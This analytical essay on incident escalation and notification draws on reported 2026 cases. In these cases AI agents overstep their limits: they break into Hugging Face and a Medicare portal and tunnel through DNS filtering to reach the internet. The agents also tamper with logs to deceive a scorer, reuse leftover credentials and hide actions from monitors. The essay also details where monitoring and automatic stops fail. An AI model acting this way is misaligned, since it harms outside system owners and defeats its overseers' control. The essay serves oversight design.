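OpenAI's specialist teams may each have seen only their own part of the problem. Its security team looks for intruders and weak points, while its alignment researchers study whether models do what people intend. A message board built by agents doesn't fit neatly into either team's work. The July responders treated the takeover as a security fault and repaired it, and OpenAI says nobody understood at the time what it implied about the models' behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party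 impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI published in September, says the company at first understood even the break-in "primarily as a security issue".

Aviation has had this difficulty on the ground, though not in the cockpit. Around Washington, the Army, the airlines and the FAA each held part of the evidence about close encounters between aircraft. They were separate organisations, and some of them didn't share data. OpenAI's teams worked for the same company, which ought to make its problem easier to fix.

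Staff may also have had too much to read. *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, a commentary on a security website, argues that the volume of output from AI systems overwhelms people's judgement. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, too many for any on-call engineer to follow in real time. This helps to explain why nobody noticed the attack between 11 and 19 July. It is a less convincing explanation for May and June, when the delay came after people had identified the important behaviour.

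The agents also responded to the repairs. When OpenAI closed one route, they found another, and on 19 July agents in a separate test used key material that earlier agents had left behind. A period without trouble after a fix is therefore weaker evidence that the fix worked than it would be for a machine. The records may also be less trustworthy. Forlini quotes METR and Redwood Research as saying that the agents ran a large project to tamper with logs of their own actions, mainly to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. However, the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so it would be unwise to assume the logs will be intact next time.

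Agents can also work much faster than the people supervising them. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, mostly on a weekend. Pilots face faster emergencies, but they have a prepared manoeuvre and the authority to carry it out. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had to work out which tests were involved and then find a way to stop them.

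Lack of time doesn't explain the earlier delays. The team in May had more than six weeks and the on-call staff in June had two weeks, far longer than a flight crew has when there is smoke in the cockpit. The activity was slow enough to investigate carefully in the spring, but by the middle of July it had become too fast, and nobody at OpenAI could have known in advance when that would happen. A one-week deadline for checking would have been reasonable in May, but on 19 July the agents were reading secrets less than three hours after the alert.

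## Telling the people outside who are affected

OpenAI could shut down its own agents, but only the owners of the outside systems they had entered could repair those systems, and the owners had to know about the problem first. Whether to notify someone outside is therefore a separate decision from whether to stop, and it needs its own action threshold because a mistake about notifying does different harm from a mistake about stopping.

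An organisation that stops needlessly wastes its own time, but a needless notice makes the recipient check something that turns out to be fine. If the notice names an innocent person to the police, it may lead to that person being frightened or injured. A late notice leaves people unable to protect themselves, even if the organisation has already contained the problem on its side.

Two cases that became public in 2026 show how much the right threshold can vary. In one, OpenAI took four weeks to tell an Australian government agency that an agent had broken into its website. In the other, OpenAI did not tell Canadian police about a user who later killed eight people.

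### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into an old statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around four to five in the morning on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. Other accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in California.

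OpenAI said its agent took aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Accounts of when OpenAI discovered the break-in also differ by a day. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August, while the Australian timeline shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The gap is probably due to the time difference across the Pacific. The team found the break-in during a review of past agent activity that OpenAI had begun after the attack on Hugging Face.

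OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. (Counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

| Interval, in Australian time | Length | Where the delay occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in on 19 June to discovery by 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI |
| Discovery to email on 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading on 11 September | 1½ days | Services Australia |
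| First reading to confirming the flaw on 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |

About two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew of the break-in, and better monitoring might have shortened that part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it is only one case, described by the company itself.

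Monitoring would not have shortened the other 29 days. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI was completing its internal investigation during that time, and that it later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI should have informed those affected much earlier. On 1 September, about three weeks after the discovery, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who may not have known about the break-in, met Marles in person. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that nobody raised it at the meeting.

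Services Australia could have started work without waiting for a full investigation of what the agent had read, because it mainly needed to know that its portal had a flaw. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so the portal had apparently remained open to the same attack for almost three months. Another intruder could have used the flaw during that time, though there is no public evidence that anyone did. Anthropic told the committee that a search of hundreds of millions of its own records had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

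### The delay at the receiving end

OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They missed the email on Thursday and found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

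The agency also had a 24-hour security centre. Phoning it might have saved most of the first day and a half, and perhaps the weekend too.

The email's wording may also have slowed the response. It described a "security vulnerability" found while reviewing model activity, then explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files. This was accurate, but staff who read tips from the public presumably see many reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. Like "priority" on Avianca 52, the word "vulnerability" didn't convey how serious the situation was.

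The government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and ordered a rapid review of its own arrangements. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the public can't tell how the review divided responsibility between the late email and the slow reply. One recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. This would address the 29-day delay at OpenAI, but not slow replies from a mailbox that staff check once a day.

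### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight victims died, five of them children aged 11 to 13, and 27 other people were wounded, according to Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. OpenAI had disabled the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "violent" activity. It told the police about the account only after the attack, when it also found that the attacker had opened a second one.

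The fullest description of what OpenAI's staff saw comes from people who are suing the company, and no court has tested it. One family alleges that an automatic system flagged the account and around 12 employees reviewed it, according to Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims*. The employees allegedly identified a "risk of serious harm to others" and asked the company's leaders to inform Canadian police, but the leaders allegedly refused. According to press reports cited by Western Standard, OpenAI decided the threat was not "imminent".

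OpenAI has acknowledged that staff flagged the account and that the company did not go to the police. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that British Columbia, which sued the company in September, says OpenAI has refused to show provincial officials the conversations. Without the conversations, outsiders can't judge how specific the warning was. The province asserts in its suit that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but police might also have visited the attacker and found no grounds to act.

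A company has good reasons to require strong evidence before reporting a user to the police. People write violent stories, vent anger they will never act on and ask a chatbot about thoughts that frighten them. The company knows little about their lives outside the conversation. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and if users expect to be reported, those most in need of help may stop asking for it.

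Numbers can strengthen this case. In an invented example, a company's software flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Reporting every account would send police to 9,995 people who posed no danger. By the action threshold formula, this makes sense only if preventing an attack is worth making about 2,000 needless reports, or about 10,000 if police could prevent only one attack in five. Many people would accept even 10,000 to prevent a school shooting. But police could not investigate that many people properly, and after thousands of harmless cases they might well take the next report less seriously.

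If human review narrows the 10,000 accounts to 50, three of which belong to future attackers, then 6% of reports would identify a future attacker. To justify reporting all 50, preventing one attack would only have to be worth about 16 needless reports, or about 80 if police could prevent one attack in five. If the family's claim is accurate, reviewers had already singled out the Tumbler Ridge account, so the large number of harmless accounts that software flags was a weak reason for not reporting it.

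Requiring an "imminent" threat is also different from requiring a probable one. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI disabled the account, so in June the threat may have been serious without being imminent. Waiting can be sensible if someone is still watching and can act as the danger gets closer. But once OpenAI closed the account, it could no longer monitor the user, as far as it knew. It had contained the misuse of its product, but the person could still carry out an attack or open another account.

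Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that OpenAI has since committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats. "Credible" describes how likely a threat is rather than how soon it will happen, so the new standard could cover a case like this one. Altman apologised in April. That month, Canada's AI minister said the country's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

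### When the legal clocks start

Laws on reporting AI incidents usually set a deadline of hours or days after a triggering event. The choice of event can matter more than the length of the deadline, because a company that takes two months to reach that event can still report on time.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a critical safety incident |
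| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | In the bill passed in 2025, learning of an incident or having grounds for a reasonable belief that one had occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | A serious incident, with no fixed number of days |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved |

Illinois has a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline that also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. New York amended its Act after the legislature passed it, and Fischer and Presta note that Illinois and New York now use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. The EU code, a voluntary agreement for companies that make general-purpose models, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lets them add details in later reports.

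"Discovering" an incident could mean seeing the first odd sign, suspecting the cause or proving it. A reasonable-belief standard is clearer because it doesn't require proof. In the Hugging Face case, a notification period that began with awareness of a model's involvement would have started only on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, rather than in May.

A slow investigation can therefore postpone the deadline. One safeguard is to require records of when staff first had reason to suspect an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to keep documentation for at least five years, which could help a regulator check that date later. Companies may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, so an early trigger need not lead to a separate report for every odd event.

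If these time limits had applied to the Medicare break-in and had started on 12 August, by which date OpenAI had documented it, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI's email came two weeks after the last of these dates.

Probably none of them applied. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe to have already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the state definition. Tumbler Ridge would probably not have met it either, because "catastrophic" in SB 53 generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than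 a billion dollars of damage.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. A law that applies only after harm has occurred can help others learn from an incident, but it can't require an earlier warning that might have prevented the harm.

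These rules also require developers to report to public authorities rather than to the people affected. In the Medicare case, the owner of the portal happened to be a government agency. If the agent had broken into a small company's server, the agent's developer could have met all these deadlines without telling that company.

### Models used only inside the company

Many of the models in the 2026 incidents were still in testing, so it matters whether reporting laws cover unreleased models. California's SB 53 probably does, because it applies to companies that train frontier models and explicitly addresses catastrophic risk from using them internally. New York's law has a similar design. But most incidents during testing would fall outside both laws unless they caused serious harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging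 Face attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

The legal position in Europe is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's Article 55 duties apply once a company places a model on the market, whereas the main model in that attack was an internal research model. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act also generally exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

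A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the rules more broadly. The official said the Commission would not apply them during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. This reading is appealing because an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not anyone sells it, but it may be harder to defend in court if the duties depend on release.

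*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as reportable but says future incidents may not be. One difference could be that a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in that attack alongside unreleased models. If only unreleased models had been involved, the argument for a duty to report would be weaker.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which considered the information insufficient and asked for more. The Commission is now planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The outcome may settle whether the Act covers such cases, but for now a company can't safely assume that the law doesn't require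 it to report them.

### Public reports and private warnings

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for regularly publishing reports of misalignment, with a slower track for cases that involve third parties. A slower track can protect the third party. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare flaw on 12 August, other people could have exploited it before Services Australia repaired it.

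A company should normally tell the affected party about a suspected incident before publishing a report, because that party can act on details that would be dangerous to publish. Such details can delay the public report. If the company delays the private warning as long, the people in most danger will hear later than they would about a harmless incident.

An organisation that tells the public about an incident late may have told the affected parties earlier. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. Fischer and Presta, who describe the case, do not say when the three companies learned of the hack.

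The recipient may also need to prepare for publication. In the tabled Australian emails, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready. Agreeing a publication date in the first conversation could have reduced that worry, as long as neither side used the agreement to delay the announcement indefinitely.

### Early notice or verified notice

A company has good reasons to investigate before it contacts anyone. Early findings can be wrong, and a false report may send the recipient's staff looking for an intruder who doesn't exist. If the company first says that an agent saw no personal data and later discovers that it did, people may already have relied on the reassurance. A company that reviews billions of agent runs could also send so many tentative warnings that recipients stop reading them.

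For a flaw in someone else's system, though, quite weak evidence can justify a warning. Suppose a needless warning takes up two days of a security analyst's time, and leaving a real flaw open for four weeks gives a 1% chance of another break-in that would take 5,000 days of work to put right. The expected loss from staying silent about a real flaw is then 50 days of work, so a warning is justified once the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 2 / (2 + 50), or about 4%. These figures are invented, but the expected damage would have to be far smaller before it made sense to wait for near certainty.

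The owner of a system can often check for an incident faster than the company whose agent entered it, because the owner has its own logs and knows which files matter. Services Australia validated the flaw in about two working days once its staff began, whereas OpenAI had spent 29 days investigating from the outside. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned more about its agents' role after contacting the company about stolen credentials. Contacting the owner can therefore help confirm a suspected incident, as well as report a confirmed one.

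Reporting a user to the police is different because a false report harms the user, who may never learn why the police came. The police still have better means of checking than the organisation does, but the risk to the user justifies a higher threshold for reporting, with human review first. The organisation should still not wait for certainty, because it may not be certain until the attack happens.

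Companies may also wait because an early admission can bring a lawsuit, scrutiny from regulators or bad publicity. Australia is considering ways to encourage earlier reporting, and companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies would still have a reason to wait unless the protection covered honest first reports that later proved wrong.

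The parliamentary committee suggested placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). These experts would have less to lose from an early report than the company's managers, but they could report only what they could see.

### What the first message should contain

The first message needs to let the recipient start protecting themselves, even if the sender can't yet explain everything. For the Medicare portal, it could have read something like this:

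> One of our AI agents broke into your Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern time. It read internal files, and the flaw it used may still be open. We have found no sign that the agent reached patient records, but we are still checking. Please restrict access to the portal and preserve its logs. Our security lead is available at any hour on the number below and will send the technical details through a secure channel. We will update you by noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

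The opening makes clear that a break-in has already happened, so the reader won't mistake the message for a routine report of a flaw. The sender separates what it has found from what it is still checking, and asks for two steps the recipient can take before the investigation ends. Giving the time zone keeps staff from searching the wrong day's logs. Setting a time for the next update makes it easier to send the first message early, because the sender knows when it can correct any mistakes.

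The sender also has to make sure somebody has read the message. OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half. A sender who had asked for an acknowledgement could have phoned within the hour when none came.

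## Writing and testing an escalation rule

A written escalation rule settles in advance what people would otherwise have to work out during an incident. It sets out which signs trigger escalation, how long people may spend checking, and what happens if nobody responds. It also names who may stop the work, who may restart it, and whom to call when the person in charge won't act. Any of these parts can fail in practice even if the rule is clearly written, and hospitals have measured one such failure on a large scale.

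### Fixed triggers in hospitals

Patients who suffer a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward have often had abnormal readings beforehand. Some hospitals set up medical emergency teams of intensive care staff to get help to these patients sooner. Ward staff can summon the team as soon as a patient meets fixed criteria, such as a breathing rate outside set limits, so a nurse doesn't have to decide whether a worry justifies disturbing a senior doctor.

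At the hospital studied in *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team*, every ward displayed the criteria prominently. A pager call and a public announcement summoned an intensive care doctor and nurse, who brought resuscitation drugs and equipment.

Studies of single hospitals had reported encouraging results after a medical emergency team started work, but these before-and-after comparisons couldn't separate the team's effect from anything else that changed over the same period. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) reports the MERIT study, a randomised trial that assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. The trial counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care over six months, and did not find that the teams reduced them.

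Staff often didn't call the team, which may be much of the explanation. According to *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, they referred only a minority of the patients who met the criteria. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* gives a failure rate of 30% before cardiac arrests in the hospitals that had teams. (Patients who went on to arrest were only some of those who met the criteria, so both statements can be true.)

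A good team looks ineffective when staff fail to call it. Suppose a team halves the risk for every patient it reaches, but staff call it for only 40% of the patients who meet the criteria. Serious events among all these patients then fall by only 20%, assuming they start with the same risk, and MERIT's 23 hospitals may be too few to detect that. MERIT is therefore better evidence of what a hospital gains in the first months of such a rule than of whether the team helps the patients it sees.

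*Recognising and responding to acute illness in patients in hospital* mentions the short time MERIT allowed for introducing the teams as another possible reason for the result. It also says that, besides the criteria, staff needed training in recording and interpreting readings, junior staff needed encouragement to call, and senior staff needed a "non-negotiable obligation" to come to the bedside. A fixed trigger removes some of the doubt about whether to call, but a nurse who expects an irritated doctor may still hesitate.

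*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009), a later analysis of the MERIT data covering 741,744 patients, linked a larger share of early calls to fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. Early calls may save lives, but hospitals where staff call early may also have more nurses or better training. Part of the link could also come from how early calls are defined. If a call counts as early only when the patient has not yet had a cardiac arrest, a hospital with fewer arrests will have a larger share of early calls, whether or not the calls helped patients.

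Comparing individual patients doesn't remove the problem. Staff may call late on nights when the ward is short-staffed, and patients probably get worse care of every kind on those nights, which could make delay look more harmful than it is. But the patients who are most obviously dying tend to get the fastest calls, so a simple comparison could also make delay look safer than it is.

### Triggers for software and AI models

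*Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's handbook for running large software services, tells engineers to declare an incident if they need a second team to fix the problem, if customers can see it, or if an hour of concentrated analysis hasn't solved it. A tired engineer can check each of these in a few seconds. The broader definition in the US standards institute's 2025 guidance takes more judgement. An organisation can use both, putting the broad definition in its policy and giving on-call engineers a list of plain signs.

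Google's triggers suit services that customers use. A test inside an AI laboratory has no customers to notice a fault, so the laboratory needs triggers based on signs that its own staff or monitors can observe. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was developing triggers based on severity, such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another organisation's security controls.

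The word "attempts" lets staff escalate before an agent succeeds. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found agents exchanging messages in a hacking test. This would also have met the trigger for unauthorised coordination, so the responders could have escalated without first working out what the messages meant for safety.

"Coordination" still needs a definition that two engineers would apply the same way. OpenAI found cases in training where an agent left a note for itself in a shared system, and another agent found it and replied. A rule that covered every such note might trigger constantly, while one that required proof of a shared plan would trigger too late. A workable rule might trigger when an agent has read or answered a message from an agent in a separate run.

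OpenAI also plans to set thresholds that separate misbehaviour during training that it must contain at once from misbehaviour it can correct while training continues or before the next run. Staff could then record minor cases without stopping for them, provided that different grades lead to different actions.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Under OpenAI's new procedure, automated monitors look for signs of misalignment in a model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

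This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, because the person who wants to continue now has to show that the alert is false.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the deadline as applying to alerts about concerning activity in general, but OpenAI's report limits it to the most severe alerts. The severity label therefore determines whether anyone has to pause. If a monitor labels a dangerous event as moderate, the deadline doesn't apply, even though nobody decided to waive it.

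The meaning of "false" matters just as much. An alert could be false because the activity never happened, was allowed, or seems to have done no harm. On 27 June the port sweep was real and staff found its source, but someone could have called that alert a false positive because a hacking test explained it. The rule would work better if staff could clear an alert only by showing that the activity did not occur or that the test's written plan permitted it.

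Half an hour will sometimes be too long. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later a Hugging Face server returned confidential data, and by 05:04 the server's credentials were on the agents' message board. If a monitor had paged staff at the moment of the upload, they could have followed the rule and still not paused the agents until 05:05.

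The rule could have helped only if an alert had come earlier, for instance when the agents reached the internet on 8 July. For activity that can do serious damage within minutes, such as an agent using someone else's credentials on an outside system, pausing the test before the half-hour check would be safer. A short pause usually does little harm to the test.

The total delay can also exceed 30 minutes, because the notification and the check can each take half an hour before anyone has to pause, and the pause itself takes time. A different OpenAI system, which monitors coding agents used inside the company, assigns a severity within 30 minutes after an interaction ends, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. If an agent works for six hours, a review at the end may be too late. AINews reports that OpenAI wants its monitor to eventually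 check actions before an agent carries them out.

### When nobody answers

In August OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if the paged staff didn't respond within a short time. Without such a system, the agents keep working when nobody answers a page, just as they do when somebody dismisses it.

Paging a second person helps if the first is asleep, but not if the paging system has failed. An automatic stop works in both cases, and it is easiest to justify for tests and training, which can usually resume later. It would be a poor default for a service that a hospital relies on, because stopping it can hurt people. A rule there might isolate one suspicious agent and leave the rest running.

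The timer should also run until someone records either that the work has paused or why the alert is false. If acknowledging the page were enough to stop the timer, the person who acknowledged it could then get distracted, and the automatic stop would never happen.

### Who may stop and who may restart

OpenAI lets paged responders end the experiment themselves, which avoids the delay of waking a manager. The company was still developing the tools responders need to find and halt tests. Responders need these tools because the authority to stop a run is of little use if they can't find it.

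OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. It makes sense for these to be different people, or at least for a restart to need more signatures than a stop. In severe cases, any trained responder should be able to stop a run alone. But an engineer who does so still has to account for the lost day, so managers would have to make clear that nobody will suffer for an honest stop that proves unnecessary.

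When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session in a less serious case, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The user usually knows the task best, but also wants it finished. Leaving the decision to the user seems acceptable when an agent has used an unnecessary option in a command, but would be a bad arrangement if the agent had broken into another company's server.

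OpenAI set a stricter condition when it paused work on its most capable models in September. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap in its network controls was closed and carrying out further red-teaming, in which people or AI agents act as attackers. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

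This was a much better test than the one in July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests about a day after rebuilding the server, but it still relied on OpenAI to judge its own repairs. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A restart rule could require someone outside the team that made a repair to try to defeat it.

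### A way around the person in charge

Hospitals in England have been introducing Martha's Rule since 2024. It lets patients, families and staff request an urgent review from a separate clinical team if they think a patient is getting worse and the ward isn't responding. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents' concerns did not lead to the care she needed.

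The separate team is the important part, because a family gains very little if its complaint goes back to the doctor who has already dismissed it. Relatives know how the patient behaved yesterday, so they may notice changes that a nurse on a new shift can't see. A hospital shouldn't judge the scheme only by how many calls lead to intensive care. The team may also find a missed medicine or a misunderstanding, and will sometimes find that the ward was right.

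An AI laboratory could similarly name a contact outside the project's chain of command who can pause work. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversees safety, and either could take up a general worry like the one in the two employees' emails. For an incident in progress, staff need one person they can reach by phone at any hour. Contractors and the owners of outside systems need the same number, because they may see the problem first.

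### The 20 September episode

An incident tested the new procedure less than four weeks after OpenAI published it. On 20 September, during a training run, an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, without permission to use the live internet. After its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot through that gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent first got the chatbot to name the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, including four on how to reach more of the internet.

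Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In July, more than eight days passed between the theft of Hugging Face's data and OpenAI's next alert, so detection had apparently become much faster.

OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

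OpenAI's public account, as reported by Business Standard, doesn't include the severity of the alert. If it was in the most severe class, the run was stopped about two hours after the deadline. If it wasn't, the classification needs review, because OpenAI's example of a severe alert is a violation of a critical security boundary. The company also said its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but the agent had reached it.

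Staff seem to have spent the time unsure what the procedure required after the automatic stop failed, rather than deciding whether the alert was false. A deadline for checking can't resolve that uncertainty unless the rule also requires staff to stop the run themselves when the automatic stop fails. People may be slower to act if they expect a machine to do it, much as bystanders in the seizure experiment were slower when they thought others could hear.

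An automatic stop triggered only by an unanswered page wouldn't have helped either, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A timer that ran until someone recorded a decision would have covered this case.

The delay seems to have done little harm. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company was again improving security after its earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. One episode can't show how often the procedure works, and OpenAI has less reason to publicise alerts that staff handled on time. But the failure on 20 September was simple, and a rehearsal might well have exposed it.

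### Would the new monitors have caught the July attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. But it used the same incident to improve those monitors, so this is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next incident, which may look different.

The claim also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have caught the July attack too, and staff would soon have found it useless. Outsiders would need to know how many other pages the new monitors would have sent in the same weeks to judge them.

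"More than a day" is too vague to show whether a page could have protected another victim. At 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before the first theft from Hugging Face, an agent ran its own code in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. A page 60 hours before the theft might have protected that customer, but one 30 hours before would have been too late. OpenAI describes the monitors as catching the "initial relevant activity", which suggests an early page, but it has not published a time.

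OpenAI reported a similar test in its work on models that run for long periods. It replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a sensible first test, but it too uses known misbehaviour and can't show how often the safeguards would interrupt harmless work.

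A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings, then run it on incidents its designers had never seen, mixed with several ordinary weeks of activity. The 20 September alert comes closest to this, since OpenAI presumably hadn't prepared for that trick. The alert is evidence in favour of the monitoring, but it is a single case, and nobody knows how many escapes went undetected.

Monitors can also miss some of an agent's actions entirely. One weakness that METR and Redwood Research found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. An escalation rule that waits for an alert does nothing in such a case, so missing monitoring data should itself count as a severe alert. Monitors also rely on a model's written reasoning, but research cited by Fortune has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model. OpenAI told reporters that it designs its training to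 make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

### An illustrative week of pages

Staff can tolerate a strict deadline only if it doesn't stop too much harmless work. Suppose a laboratory gets 20 severe pages in a week, of which one is real, and 30% of the false ones take staff more than half an hour to clear. They then pause work needlessly about six times (0.3 × 19 = 5.7). If they also pause for the real problem, about 15% of their pauses are justified.

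| Severe pages a week | Real | False pages not cleared in time | Needless pauses | Share of pauses that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30% | 5.7 | 15% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 20 | 5 | 30% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 100 | 1 | 30% | 29.7 | 3% |

In the first row, a page that staff can't clear has a 15% chance of being real, so by the action threshold, pausing is right if an unstopped incident is at least about six times as bad as a needless pause. Most laboratories would accept that ratio for an agent that may be attacking another company. In the last row, the ratio is about 30. That may still be acceptable, but researchers who lose four or five runs a day will probably start to resist the rule.

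More pages also make each one harder to check. If pages arrive at random, the chance that another arrives during a half-hour check is about 6% with 20 pages a week and 26% with 100. In a real attack, pages would tend to arrive together, leaving staff the least time for each.

Managers may respond by pressing staff to clear alerts faster. Some of the gain in speed could be genuine, for example if engineers get better access to the logs. But staff under pressure may accept a plausible explanation without checking it. The next table compares a year of careful work with a year of hasty work, with 20 alerts a week, one of which is real. It assumes that haste raises the chance of clearing a real alert from 5% to 30%.

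| Over a year | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| False pages not cleared in time | 30% | 10% |
| Needless pauses | 296 | 99 |
| Real alerts wrongly cleared | 2.6 | 15.6 |
| Share of pauses that are justified | 14% | 27% |

The hasty team would look better on an ordinary report because it pauses far less often and its pauses are justified almost twice as often. But it lets six times as many real problems continue. It avoids 198 needless pauses and wrongly clears 13 more real alerts, which is worthwhile only if an unstopped incident is less than about 15 times as bad as a needless pause. Since nobody sees the wrongly cleared alerts at the time, managers could keep rewarding the team's haste for months.

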